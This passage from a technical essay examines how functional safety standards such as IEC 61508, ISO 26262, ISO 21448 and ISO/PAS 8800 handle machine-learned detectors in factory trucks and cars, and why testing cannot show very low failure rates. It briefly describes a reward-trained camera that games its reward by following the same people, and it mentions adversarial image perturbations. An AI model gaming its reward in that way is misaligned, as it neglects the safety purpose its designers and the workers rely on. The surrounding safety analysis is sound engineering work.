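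The person detector's missing specification also affects its safety target. The definition of a safety function depends on its specification, so a vague specification is likely to undermine even the definition of a tolerable level of safety, according to the report. If nobody has decided whether an arm reaching round a rack counts as a person, two engineers may calculate different miss rates from the same test and disagree about whether the detector meets its target. The report suggests writing an extremely detailed specification, covering the whole environment with training data, or combining the two. Neither the specification nor the data can be complete for a busy factory, though they could come closer for a fenced-off aisle with fixed lamps.

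Changes in the factory can also make a good detector unsafe, in two ways. In data drift, the inputs stop resembling the training data, for example because the owner fits new lamps, winter brings darker afternoons, or a technician replaces the camera with a slightly different model. In concept drift, the inputs stay the same but the right answer changes. Suppose the truck uses a learned rule that a person nine metres away is at a safe distance. If the owner raises the truck's top speed, nine metres may no longer be enough, even though the camera's images look the same. Somebody has to monitor the truck while it is working to notice drift. Correcting drift usually means an update, and the engineers have to know when it is safe to install the update and how to tell if it has failed.

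Systems that learn from rewards have their own difficulties. In one of the report's examples, a moving camera earns a reward for every person it detects. It learns to score highly by following the same people around, so it may miss something critical elsewhere. The truck's detector avoids this problem because it learns from labelled photographs and does not control where the camera points.

TR 5469 also covers attacks. An input may exploit an ordinary programming mistake, such as the missing check in the sixteen-entry list, and existing security standards deal with that. But an attacker can also make changes to an image that are too small for people to see, yet cause the network to give a completely different answer. Those standards aren't sufficient for this kind of attack, because no program malfunctions. TR 5469 adds that noise or a hardware fault might shift the answer too, so this is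 a concern even in a factory that nobody is trying to attack.

Later chapters collect methods for testing, for supervising a network with other components and for running the development process. One annex goes through how the software part of IEC 61508 applies to AI. The report gives a thorough list of problems and a choice of remedies, but it doesn't establish which remedies would be enough at SIL 2 or SIL 3. It describes extending the statistics used for random hardware failures to learned software as "a relatively novel approach".

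### The third edition of IEC 61508

The committee responsible for IEC 61508 has included the classes in the third edition. The IEC draft of Part 1, the general requirements, applies to class I software, and to class II only "in combination with the additional requirements provided in ISO/IEC TS 22440", a separate technical specification. Class III appears only in a note, which allows engineers to apply SILs to the hardware that runs software of any class. A factory could therefore buy a class III detector that runs on hardware meeting SIL 3, even though the standard would not cover the detector itself.

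That would be a change from the 2010 edition, because class II software would have a recognised route to a SIL regardless of what the old row on fault correction covers. Class III software would fall outside the standard's scope, so a developer could no longer try to justify it as an exception to a technique table.

The draft scope of Part 3, on software, differs from that of Part 1. IEC lists class I and then, after a semicolon, "software technology class II and III", as if the part applied to all three classes. TS 22440 appears only in a note, as a source of further details, and notes in international standards can't impose requirements. Read literally, the two scopes would exclude a class III person detector from Part 1 but include it in Part 3.

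This looks more like unfinished editing than a deliberate extension. In the published clause, "software algorithms" is followed directly by "software technology". For the definitions of the classes, Part 1 cites clauses 3.2.15 to 3.2.17 of Part 4, but Part 3 cites 3.2.14 to 3.2.16. In the 2025 draft of Part 4, clause 3.2.17 is "direct verification", which concerns checking the output of software tools. Part 3 depends on Part 1, so the narrower scope would probably prevail in a dispute. Still, a supplier with a class III detector would have an obvious reason to quote the wording of Part 3.

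The final texts have gone to the vote that closes in November, and IEC registered Part 3 for that vote on 1 June 2026. IEC's summary of Part 1 lists a clarification of the scope on "artificial intelligence", with "software technology class" in brackets, so the classes have survived in some form. But the summary refers to "external guidance" where the 2025 draft had "additional requirements", and a developer may depart from guidance and still claim conformity.

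IEC lists ten significant changes to Part 3, none of which mentions AI. One concerns "data driven systems", but this almost certainly doesn't refer to machine learning, because the corresponding annex in the 2025 draft was about systems configured by application data. On the truck, this data would include a file with the speed limit for each aisle.

Until the new edition comes out, the 2010 edition applies, including its row on fault correction.

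### Leaving the hard part to TS 22440

For the person detector, nearly everything that matters would then be in TS 22440. BSI, the British standards body, describes it as a series on the same three uses of AI as TR 5469. BSI says that experts from the international committee on AI, which prepared TR 5469, are writing the series with experts from the committee on functional safety. The comment period on a committee draft of Part 3, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, closed in April 2026. Part 3 contains examples of application. A committee draft is an early stage, when national bodies can still ask for substantial changes.

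This arrangement is open to objection. IEC 61508 is the basic standard from which committees in other industries derive their own, yet it would refer readers elsewhere for the most difficult kind of software. If the requirements in TS 22440 were published after the third edition, developers of class II software would have a route to compliance that they couldn't yet follow. A customer who saw "complies with IEC 61508" on a learned detector would also need to ask which version of TS 22440 the supplier had used and how the supplier had decided that the detector was class II.

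There are also good reasons to put rules for neural networks in a separate technical specification. The second edition dates from 2010 and will have been in force for about 17 years by 2027. Any such rules written into it would have predated nearly all of today's methods. ISO and IEC use technical specifications for subjects that are still developing, and can revise one without reopening the whole standard. The joint group also brings in expertise in training networks, which a functional safety committee may lack.

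It seems right to put the methods in a separate document, as long as anyone claiming conformity has to follow them. The boundary between class II and class III needs more care, because it determines whether the standard covers the software. The draft of Part 4 adds definitions of the classes to IEC 61508. But if those definitions resemble the ones in TR 5469, the boundary will still depend on whether the methods used are good enough, which TS 22440 is supposed to determine.

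### A more cautious answer from the railways

The European railway committee faced a similar choice with EN 50716, the standard for railway software, which has a row for "Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning" in its own table on software architecture. A draft amendment of April 2026, available through iTeh Standards' *Railway Applications*, leaves the technical requirements unchanged and adds only clarifications and guidance. The committee argues that standards for verifying AI in safety-critical uses are still at an early stage, which makes it hard to refer to them or to relax the existing provisions. It also wants developers to be free to explore AI where this is safe, and thinks that guidance without new requirements allows this.

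The guidance treats machine learning partly as ordinary software. If a learned function has to meet a SIL, programmers must write the untrained model and the training algorithm to the usual requirements for that SIL. The committee expects that the usual techniques will still be necessary, but that others will have to be added to cover the training process and the trained result.

It then lists four challenges that it calls "hard", meaning that nobody can yet be confident of solving them with existing techniques or those under development. The first is to make the training data complete and accurate enough that the system is very unlikely to meet a situation the data don't represent. The second is to verify trained software when engineers can't analyse its structure and so don't know how much of it their tests have covered. The third is to validate that the algorithm has learned the correct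 function, although the point of learning is to handle cases nobody defined beforehand. The fourth combines adversarial attacks with the network's lack of any causal understanding.

This comes close to putting all machine learning that carries out a safety function in class III of TR 5469. That may be too pessimistic for simple cases. Engineers can analyse the structure of the learned stopping formula, and for a network like those in ACAS Xu they can prove some statements over a whole range of inputs. But the committee's description seems accurate for a camera that looks for people on the track.

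The amendment is less strict about AI that helps programmers. It states that the architecture table concerns software that runs on the railway and doesn't directly apply to support tools or to producing source code. Developers who use a cloud-based tool should record the versions of its models and data, and consider keeping local copies in case the supplier changes or withdraws the tool. National bodies had until 26 June 2026 to comment.

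### What European law adds

A technical report is not binding, but a factory truck sold in the European Union must also comply with the Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027. The regulation lists products whose manufacturers must involve an independent body before declaring conformity, and the list includes safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches".

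It is unclear whether this rule covers the person detector, whose behaviour came from machine learning but was fixed before installation. If "self-evolving" means learning in use, the rule applies mainly to components that TR 5469 would exclude from any safety function, and the detector's manufacturer might avoid the independent check. If it also covers behaviour that evolved during training, the detector needs the check. The second reading fits the rule's purpose better, since a trained network is hard for an assessor to inspect whether or not it is still learning, but the first is closer to the ordinary meaning of "self-evolving".

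The answer can also affect how the truck is treated under the EU's AI Act. As adopted in 2024, before it was amended in 2026, the Act classed an AI safety component as high-risk if certain EU laws, including those on machinery, required an independent conformity assessment of the product. The component's provider then had to manage risks throughout the system's life, keep technical documentation and logs, and allow for human oversight. The training data had to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete. This data requirement is close to the first of the railway committee's four challenges, which the committee doesn't expect anyone to be confident of solving yet.

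## What do ISO 26262 and its companion standards demand when the software is learned?

ISO 26262 has no row on artificial intelligence like the one in IEC 61508 that the factory truck's developer has to argue about. A carmaker may therefore train a neural network to detect pedestrians for the driverless city car if it meets the standard's other requirements at ASIL D, many of which are about lines of code. ISO 26262 also covers only harm caused by a malfunction, and a network can miss a pedestrian while everything in the car works as designed. ISO has since published three companion documents that deal with parts of this problem: ISO 21448 (2022), ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) and ISO/TS 5083 (2025).

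### Which techniques carry over

Salay and colleagues went through the 75 software techniques in the 2011 edition to see which ones still work when training replaces programming. They assumed that programmers would go on writing the architecture and that learning would supply only individual units, so they concentrated on the 34 techniques for units. Some work as they are, some need adapting, and some make no sense for a network:

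| Technique | Verdict | On the car's detector |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis of boundary values | Works as it is | Test it with a pedestrian at exactly the greatest distance it must cover |
| Fault injection | Works as it is | Cut some of the network's connections, or change some of its numbers at random, and see what happens |
| Walk-through, in which colleagues go through the code step by step | Needs adapting | Nobody can read the network's numbers, so reviewers need some summary of what it responds to |
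| Ban on using one variable name for several purposes | Doesn't apply | A trained network has no variable names |

About 40% of the unit techniques (roughly 14) don't apply to learned software at all, and the share is about the same among those the standard highly recommends. Many of the highly recommended techniques that can still be used are for the lower ASILs, so the result is less encouraging for a detector that needs ASIL D.

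Radlak, Szczepankiewicz and colleagues (2020), in *Organization of machine learning based product development as per ISO 26262*, attribute a more favorable figure to Salay's work, saying that developers can use or adapt 70% of the highly recommended unit techniques. They also point out that, with either figure, the count shows which techniques developers can carry out on a network, but not how well those techniques catch the network's mistakes.

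In Salay and Czarnecki's count, which weights a highly recommended method twice as heavily as a recommended one, a missing specification rules out about half of the verification and testing methods. If engineers have a specification but can't interpret the implementation, 97% of the testing methods remain, but only 26% of verification methods such as inspections. The person detector has both problems, so its developer can use at most 26% of the verification methods and 52% of the testing methods, the lower of the two figures in each case.

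Salay and colleagues suggested that ISO 26262 could state the purpose of each technique and let developers choose another way to achieve it. For instance, the ban on reusing variable names helps reviewers understand a program. For a neural network, a developer could instead offer a tool that highlights the part of an image the network responded to. This seems sensible, but it makes the assessor's job harder, because judging whether a substitute serves the purpose is more difficult than checking whether a program reuses a variable name.

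The second edition of ISO 26262, published in 2018, extended the standard from passenger cars to trucks, buses and motorcycles but did not close this gap. Radlak and colleagues found that the new edition's requirements still did not cover matters such as data sets and the difficulty of interpreting a network. They proposed adding the extra work to documents that ISO 26262 already requires, starting with the first description of the vehicle function, because they feared that a new standard would duplicate or contradict the existing one.

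The third edition should cover some of this. UL's *What to expect with version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) predicted that it would tailor the software part to machine learning and appear in 2027. By July 2026, Omnex's *Automotive Standards Update* (2026) put publication in the second quarter of 2028, with a draft for national votes at the end of 2027. UL and Omnex sell services to companies that use these standards, and neither sets the timetable. Omnex's schedule leaves only about three months between that draft and the final one, so a further delay wouldn't be surprising. DIN's *Road vehicles*, a project record from the German standards institute, shows that work on Part 3 began in October 2024. The software part has attracted the most comments so far, about 300. Omnex lists training data and drift in neural networks among the gaps the committees still have to address.

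### Harm without a malfunction

ISO 26262's definition of a hazard covers only harm caused by "malfunctioning behaviour of the item", where the item is the system under development. Suppose a car hits a woman crossing the road with the sun low behind her because the network gives her too low a score and the detector outputs "clear". An investigator would find nothing broken, since the camera was clean, the processor was sound and the program did its arithmetic correctly.

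The miss is certainly a failure under the 2004 definition of dependability, and it could be called a malfunction, since the designers meant the detector to find her. But an engineer who applies ISO 26262 looks for broken parts and departures from a specification, and might find neither here. Salay and colleagues describe another kind of harm that the standard's definition of hazard leaves out. A driver who overestimates an assistance system may stop watching the road, or lose the skill to take over, even though the system never malfunctions and the driver doesn't clearly misuse it. They recommend a broader definition.

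ISO instead addressed this kind of harm in a separate standard, ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF). A preliminary version in 2019 covered levels 1 and 2 of driving automation, at which a person still drives or supervises. The 2022 standard covers emergency braking and similar systems, as well as levels 1 to 5, which include cars that need no driver.

The standard's central idea is the functional insufficiency, a limit of specification or performance that can cause harm even when nothing has malfunctioned. If nobody required the detector to find people lying in the road, its specification is insufficient. If it is supposed to find people against a low sun but often can't, its performance is insufficient. A functional insufficiency causes harm only when a triggering condition sets off the hazardous behaviour. A triggering condition is a particular circumstance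 of the scenario, such as the low sun in the woman's case.

This resembles the dormant fault in the sixteen-entry list, which had no effect until a seventeenth object appeared. A programmer can remove that fault once it is found, but a functional insufficiency may be impossible to remove completely, because some images don't contain enough information. Engineers then have to make the triggering condition rarer or its consequences milder. They could improve the lens, add a sensor that sunlight doesn't dazzle, slow the car when the sun is ahead, or exclude such streets from the operational design domain.

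### Known and unknown scenarios

ISO 21448 divides scenarios by whether they are hazardous for the car and whether the engineers know about them:

| | Known | Unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous | A pedestrian crosses with the sun low behind her, and tests have shown that the detector often misses her | A man crosses behind a mattress he is carrying. Nobody has considered this, and the detector would miss him |
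| Not hazardous | A pedestrian crosses in plain view at noon | A woman crosses on stilts. Nobody has considered this either, but the detector would find her |

Engineers work on the top row, which holds the hazardous scenarios. They change the car until the risk from the known ones is acceptable, and they search for unknown ones by analysis, simulation and driving. Discovering the mattress scenario moves it left, from unknown to known, but doesn't make the car safer. The scenario moves down, out of the hazardous row, only when the car or its operating conditions change.

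The unknown scenarios may well matter more than the known ones, even if each is very rare. If one pedestrian encounter in 500 involves low sun, and the detector misses one person in 50 in those conditions, low sun causes one miss in 25,000 encounters. Suppose the engineers then improve the lens and the training data until the detector misses only one person in 1,000 in low sun, which reduces the rate to one miss in 500,000 encounters. There might still be a hundred scenarios that nobody has thought of, each arising once in a million encounters, in which the detector misses half the people. Together they would cause one miss in 20,000 encounters, 25 times the rate from low sun after the improvements.

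ISO 21448 gives engineers a good vocabulary for describing performance limits, but less help with the network itself. Salay and Czarnecki observed in 2018 that the preliminary version, then still in preparation, dealt with these limits in hazard analysis and whole-vehicle tests but set no requirements for developing the software. An engineer could therefore use it to identify low sun as a triggering condition, but not to decide what to do about the training data.

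### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), better known as ISO/PAS 8800, is meant to fill that gap. It is a "publicly available specification", which needs less agreement among countries than a full international standard. It covers safety-related AI in all production road vehicles except mopeds, and it adapts the two older standards for different kinds of trouble:

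| What goes wrong | Where the developer looks |
|---|---|
| A memory chip corrupts one of the network's numbers | ISO 26262, for random hardware failures |
| A conversion program drops part of the network on its way to the car's processor | ISO 26262, for systematic failures, with changes from ISO/PAS 8800 |
| Low sun hides a pedestrian from a network that works as built | ISO 21448, with extensions from ISO/PAS 8800 |
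| A learned engine controller makes a bad choice although nothing has broken | ISO/PAS 8800 but not ISO 21448, which covers only functions that depend on awareness of the surroundings |

The document doesn't use the technology classes of TR 5469 directly, although ISO notes that AI for which ISO 26262 is sufficient corresponds to class I. It also doesn't specify how well a detector must perform because, according to ISO, the applications are too varied and the technology is changing too quickly for detailed requirements that would guarantee an acceptably low risk. It sets out the work that should lead to a convincing safety argument for a particular vehicle. The city car's developer could do this work as follows.

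The analysis of hazards comes first, and the developer does it under the older standards, because ISO/PAS 8800 leaves it out. It produces a requirement for the detector, such as "report every pedestrian in the car's path in time to stop". The developer then has to refine this into AI safety requirements. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) lists what the specification recommends drawing on:

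- the detector's functional requirements
- the safety requirements that engineers have allocated to it
- a definition of the inputs it will receive
- desirable safety properties
- safety analyses
- insufficiencies that come to light on the road

At 50 km/h, a car that brakes hard after half a second needs about 21 metres to stop on a dry road. To allow for rain, the developer might require the detector to report pedestrians from 40 metres away on lit city streets, by day and night. The developer would also need to set limits for each type of error. The detector can miss a pedestrian, report her too late, or place her a metre to the left, on the pavement, where the car wouldn't brake for her. A single score for average accuracy would hide these differences. Salay and Czarnecki note that if only an object's position matters for safety, its label does not need the same rigour. For example, if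 the car brakes for anything solid in its lane, confusing pedestrians with cyclists poses little risk.

The data have a lifecycle of their own, with seven stages: safety analysis, requirements, design, implementation, verification, validation and maintenance. The safety analysis looks for ways the data could lead to harm, for example because the recording cars drove mostly in summer, or because the people who marked the images overlooked anybody sitting on a kerb. The requirements and design follow from this analysis, and implementation includes collecting and marking the images. In verification, the developer checks that the data meet the requirements, such as including 5,000 images with low sun, and in validation, that the requirements were right for the city in question. Maintenance keeps the collection up to date as the streets change.

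Developers have to choose which combinations of hazards to cover with data, because there are too many to cover them all. Radlak and colleagues cite researchers who identified 1,470 separate hazards for computer vision. A hundred test images of each would make 147,000, which a carmaker can manage. But low sun may be harmless on its own and dangerous on a wet road, so combinations need testing too. The 1,470 hazards form more than a million pairs, and a hundred images of each pair would make about 108 million. The developer's reasons for its choice are part of the safety argument.

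ISO/PAS 8800 also proposes a model of how errors arise in an AI system, with a causal chain, classes of root cause, and a grading of errors by their effect on safety. The grading is useful because most of a detector's mistakes are harmless. Missing a man on the pavement for a single image as he walks away from the road is far less dangerous than missing a woman in the car's lane for a full second. A simple count of wrong images might give the two errors similar weight.

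For tracing causes, one of its annexes works through an example of STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), a method that treats an accident as a failure of control. Applied to the detector, its four steps might go like this:

1. The engineers define what they want to prevent, which is hitting a pedestrian.
2. They draw the control structure, in which the detector informs a planner and the planner commands the brakes.
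3. They identify unsafe control actions, such as no braking when somebody is in the lane.
4. They look for scenarios that could lead to each one.

The detector might miss the woman, or it might find her in only every second image and the planner might discard the detections because they are intermittent. If separate teams test the detector and the planner, they could easily overlook the second failure, since both parts could meet their own requirements.

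Verification and validation start with the network alone, on images kept out of its training. The developer then tests it as part of the AI system, on the processor that the car will use. Engineers often round a network's numbers to make it run faster, and the rounded version may miss people whom the original found. Engineers can run some tests in simulation, where they can put a pedestrian in front of the car in any sunlight. But the detector may respond differently to simulated people and real ones, so they also need physical tests, for example with dummies on a track.

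The developer then has to bring all this together in an assurance argument, which is the AI system's part of the safety case. There the developer uses both measured targets and reasoning to show that the detector adds no unreasonable risk. ISO's August 2024 draft includes "assurance claim points", places in the argument where the developer gives separate grounds for confidence. These might support an assumption (the test streets resemble the real ones), an inference (a good score on 50,000 images means few misses on the road) or a piece of evidence (the marks on the images are correct). They address a weakness of long safety arguments, in which the doubtful step may be one that nobody thought to defend.

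After the car goes on sale, the carmaker collects data from the road, evaluates new risks, takes countermeasures and regularly reviews the safety argument. If electric scooters become popular and the detector often misses their riders, the carmaker might first lower the car's speed where scooters are common, then retrain the network, repeat the validation, obtain approval again and install the new version. It can't test the new version only on scooter riders, because retraining may also change how the network detects other road users.

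Missed detections are hard to monitor with any detector, because a car that misses a pedestrian and happens not to hit her has no record of the miss. The carmaker needs another way to find out, such as a laser scanner that disagrees with the camera. Sometimes the detector's own output provides the evidence, as when it first reports a pedestrian at 10 metres but should have reported her at 40.

### Early experience with ISO/PAS 8800

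*AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) applied ISO/PAS 8800 to a learned program that estimates the charge left in a car's battery. The first step was to decide which parts of the system ISO 26262 could still cover and which needed ISO/PAS 8800. The paper treats the two documents as sufficient for a system without complex sensors, and leaves out ISO 21448. This is a useful trial but an easy one. Charge is a single quantity that engineers can measure in a laboratory and compare with the program's estimate, whereas a program that detects pedestrians first needs a definition of what counts as a pedestrian.

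*Taming Silent Failures* (2025) presents FAME, a monitor that checks an AI component while the vehicle is running and can put the vehicle in a safe state. The paper maps the monitor to ISO 26262 as an independent safety mechanism, and to the parts of ISO/PAS 8800 on monitoring, risk control and human oversight. Its strong point is that engineers can trace a safety goal to a formal specification and from there to the monitor's verdicts in use. But the mapping is the developers' judgment, not an assessor's, and writing a formal specification again raises the difficulty of defining what a pedestrian looks like.

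*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) makes a more basic criticism. ISO/PAS 8800 assumes that somebody has already used the older ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to turn the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into targets for the AI component, such as error rates. According to the paper, those standards don't produce such targets for level 3 systems, in which the car drives itself under certain conditions and a person must take over when asked.

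The calculation for the city car shows how much this matters. Take the EU's indicative rate of 10⁻⁷ deaths an hour and give a tenth of it to misses by the detector. If a pedestrian depends on the car's braking once in 100 hours, and one miss in ten is fatal, then:

encounters per hour × chance of a miss × chance of death = tolerable deaths per hour

0.01 × *p* × 0.1 = 10⁻⁸, so *p* = 10⁻⁵

The detector is allowed to miss one such pedestrian in 100,000. But engineers test detectors on images, and the camera might take ten images of her while there is still time to stop. If one detection is enough and the misses are independent, the detector is allowed to miss her in nearly a third of the images, because 0.316¹⁰ is about 10⁻⁵. If the low sun that hides her in one image hides her in all ten, the detector is allowed to miss her in only one image in 100,000. The same target for the vehicle therefore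 leads to requirements for the network that differ by a factor of more than 30,000, depending on how strongly the misses are correlated. Engineers can measure this correlation, but they have to do so before they can set a requirement for the network.

The paper's alternative applies mostly the same statistical methods to learned and hand-written components, with extra care over problems such as overfitting, in which a network learns accidental details of its training data. This would let a carmaker judge the whole chain from camera to brakes by one standard. It also departs from ISO 26262's tradition of inferring safety from the rigour of development.

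*I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) examined language models as vehicle components and found the solutions in ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 21448 incomplete. ISO/PAS 8800 has only a few short sections on value alignment, meaning whether a system pursues what people intend. Delay is also a long-standing problem, because a large model may take too long to answer. The paper also notes that an outside supplier trains the model, so another company holds some of the evidence a carmaker needs.

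ISO already lists the specification as due for revision. The revision of ISO 21448 is further off. According to Omnex, a draft will go out for national votes at the end of 2028.

### Safety for the whole automated vehicle

Even a car with a perfect person detector could swerve into a cyclist or stop on a level crossing. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (2025), known as ISO/TS 5083, covers the complete driving system at levels 3 and 4. (At level 4 the car needs no human driver within its operational design domain.) It gives guidance on design, verification, validation and what to do once the cars are in use, and it outlines cybersecurity. HORIBA MIRA's *ISO/TS 5083 Has Landed* calls it a breakthrough, but the engineering company led the British delegation that worked on the standard, so it is not a neutral judge.

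An annex to ISO/TS 5083 applies ISO/PAS 8800 to automated driving, so developers can use the two documents together. For the city car, ISO/TS 5083 would help the developer decide how the car as a whole should respond to pedestrians, and ISO/PAS 8800 would help it develop the network that detects them.

Its main weakness is that it exempts any driving system, or related element, that was in operation or under development before its publication in April 2025. This is reasonable for hardware a company has already built, but when the company retrains a network every few months, it is unclear when the old system ends and a new one begins. A carmaker could claim the exemption for years by describing each new version as an update.

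### When one network does all the driving

ISO/TS 5083 and ISO/PAS 8800 are harder to apply to a car that has no separate person detector. An end-to-end design has none, because a single network turns camera images into steering or braking commands. An early example from 2016 learned to steer from raw sensor data, without separate programs for finding lanes or planning a path.

Salay and colleagues advised in 2017 that ISO 26262 should not encourage end-to-end designs. Under the standard, software should be built from components, each with its own function and small enough for an assessor to understand. The designers of an end-to-end network don't assign a function to each layer. Even if researchers find a part that seems to respond to pedestrians, retraining on slightly different data can change what every part responds to. In some cases the network also needs exponentially more training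 data than a design with a programmed architecture. Radlak and colleagues also left end-to-end designs out of their scheme.

Not all of industry has followed this advice. In early 2024 Tesla began releasing version 12 of its driver-assistance software to customers. According to the release notes, a single end-to-end network for city streets replaced more than 300,000 lines of code. A driver had to supervise the system, so it was level 2 and outside the scope of ISO/TS 5083. The exemption for existing systems would probably have excluded it anyway.

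ISO/PAS 8800 neither forbids end-to-end networks nor gives special rules for them. ISO says the document is not restricted to particular AI methods or vehicle functions, and one of its annexes covers identifying software units within systems based on neural networks. A developer might, for example, treat the layers that process images as one unit and the layers that choose a path as another. This would restore something like the architecture that ISO 26262 expects, but the objection about retraining remains unless the developer can keep each unit's function stable.

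Engineers could train the network to mark pedestrians as well as drive, then test the marks as they would test a separate detector. But if the driving part also receives other information from the images, the car may brake for a pedestrian the network hasn't marked, or fail to brake for one it has. Accurate marks would be some evidence that the network can detect pedestrians, but engineers would still have to test what the car does.

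End-to-end designs have a safety argument in their favour. The planner that discarded flickering reports caused trouble at the boundary between two components, and a network without that boundary could learn to use the weak evidence in each image. Salay and colleagues' objection is about what an assessor can check, and it doesn't show that such cars hit more people. An end-to-end design is still a serious disadvantage for a carmaker that has to make a case at ASIL D before the car goes on sale, because the assessor would have little to go on except the behaviour of the whole car.

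## Can testing show that a learned component fails rarely enough?

An assessor who learns little from reading a network's numbers can still run the network and count its failures. The best possible result is a test with no failures, which puts an upper limit on the failure rate at a chosen confidence level. Suppose the truck's person detector fails dangerously at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance that it runs for *T* hours without a dangerous failure is e^(−λ*T*), which is 5% when λ*T* is about 3. A detector with a rate of 3/*T* or higher would therefore fail at least once in at least 95% of such tests, so engineers who see no failure can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/*T*. (At 70% confidence the 3 becomes 1.2, which is the source of ISO 26262's 1.2 billion hours for reused software.) Similarly, after *n* demands without a miss, they can say with 95% confidence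 that the chance of failure on a demand is below about 3/*n*.

To claim even the weakest performance in each SIL band with 95% confidence, the truck's maker would need this much testing without a failure:

| Grade | Demands | Hours, for frequent demands or continuous use | Time for 1,000 trucks running day and night |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 30 | 300,000 | 12.5 days |
| SIL 2 | 300 | 3 million | 4 months |
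| SIL 3 | 3,000 | 30 million | 3.4 years |
| SIL 4 | 30,000 | 300 million | 34 years |

The last row corresponds to a rate of 10⁻⁸ failures an hour. A manufacturer with ten trucks would need 3.4 years just to reach SIL 1.

These are minimum figures, and a good detector can easily fail the test. One with half the permitted failure rate has only a 22% chance of getting through without a failure, and one with a tenth of it has a 74% chance. A longer test that tolerates a few failures is fairer. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) gives a formula for its length:

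*n* ≥ (*z*/*d*)² × *p*

Here *p* is the failure probability that the engineers expect, *d* is the margin of error they will accept, and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The truck's detector is allowed to miss at most one person in 5,000. If the engineers expect it to miss one in 10,000 and accept a margin of error of one in 10,000, they need about 38,000 demands, compared with 15,000 for the failure-free test. They should expect only about four misses in those demands, so the formula is rather rough here.

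### Rates too low to test

Two papers set out the limits of this approach for hand-written software in the early 1990s. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) uses Bayesian statistics, in which an assessor updates initial beliefs about the failure rate (the prior) with test results. If the prior treats every rate as equally plausible, the chance of running another *t* hours without a failure after *T* failure-free hours is *T*/(*T* + *t*). A detector that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure therefore has a 50% chance of running another 1,000 without one, and a 95% chance of running another 53. Establishing a 50% chance of a billion failure-free hours would take a billion hours of testing without a failure.

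A more confident prior shortens the test, but then most of the final confidence comes from the prior. In one example, the requirement is a 50% chance of running for a million hours without failure, and the developer can test for only 1,000 hours. An assessor who believed beforehand that the system had a 46% chance of lasting a million hours could accept it after it passed the test, which would raise her estimate to 50%.

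Butler and Finelli at NASA reached the same conclusion without priors in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered an aircraft system with a permitted failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour flight. At that rate, the system fails about once in 10¹⁰ hours, so engineers running 10,000 copies at once would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

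Fixing each failure and continuing to test doesn't help enough either. The most frequent faults tend to show up first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves the software less. In test data from a command and control system, Littlewood and Strigini found that after 40 failures, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure. After 130 failures, it was 70 times. Butler and Finelli extrapolated the trend from six bugs that researchers had removed from a program. They calculated that engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the aircraft target, and that the last one alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

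Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND report of 2016, applied the failure-free calculation to automated cars. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so the chance of getting through a mile without a death was *R* = 1 − 1.09 × 10⁻⁸. To show with confidence *C* that automated cars do at least as well, they must cover this many miles without killing anybody:

*n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln(*R*) = ln(0.05) / ln(0.9999999891) ≈ 275 million

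A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover the required distance of about 275 million miles. By the same method, one death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculate that a developer would need to observe about 96 deaths to estimate the death rate to within 20%, which would take 8.8 billion miles at human drivers' death rate.

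Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles would be enough to compare injury rates. But the injury rate isn't a reliable guide to the death rate, because the ratio of 70 to 1 comes from human drivers. A network that avoids parking bumps but occasionally fails to detect a person at high speed could cause many more deaths per injury.

### When demands are rare, testers can stage them

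Butler and Finelli describe one exception. A test can be short, even for a very low failure rate, if the system receives few inputs in use and testers can supply them much faster. Testing to their aircraft target would take 16 days if the system received one input a month and each input took a tenth of a second to test. They set this case aside because flight controls process at least ten inputs a second.

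The exception matters for the factory truck. It was expected to face only one demand every two years, but a tester could push a dummy into its path once a minute. At that rate, 15,000 demands would take 250 hours, which is practical, even though the detector needs SIL 3. In the busier factory, with a demand every week, the detector must miss fewer than two people in a million. Showing this would take about 1.6 million demands, or three years of nonstop testing. Testing the city car, which was allowed to miss one pedestrian in 100,000, would take 300,000 encounters and about 5,000 hours. In ordinary driving, where cars meet one such pedestrian every 100 hours, that many encounters would take 30 million hours.

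The calculation holds only if the staged demands are, in effect, drawn independently and at random from the demands that the truck will face in use. Repeating a test 15,000 times with the same dummy in the same aisle gives an amount of evidence closer to that from one demand than from 15,000.

### A benchmark score is not a failure rate

Developers of detectors usually report accuracy on a set of images. Converting that figure directly into failures per hour is wrong in at least two ways, and it produces a target that no detector could come near. At ten images a second, a detector makes 36,000 decisions an hour. If every wrong decision were a dangerous failure, a limit of 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures an hour would allow an error probability of about 2.8 × 10⁻¹³ per image. A detector with 99.9% accuracy would have 36 failures an hour, more than three billion times the limit.

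First, errors in successive images are correlated. A coat on a hook may cause the same detection error for five minutes, and the resulting 3,000 errors are really one mistake. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) therefore counts one decision each time the vehicle requests one from the software, however many camera images went into it. Even these decisions are not fully independent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) adds a second unknown, the probability that a failure is immediately followed by another, to the usual failure probability.

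Second, most errors are harmless, but accuracy counts them the same as dangerous ones. Suppose a benchmark has 100,000 images, 1,000 of which show a person in the truck's path, and two detectors each make 100 mistakes on it. The first reports a person 100 times when the way is clear, and the second misses 100 of the 1,000 people. Both score 99.9%, but the first detector's false alarms would only be a nuisance, while the second detector's mistakes would injure workers. A detector that always outputs "clear" would miss every person and still score 99%.

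The useful calculation goes through demands:

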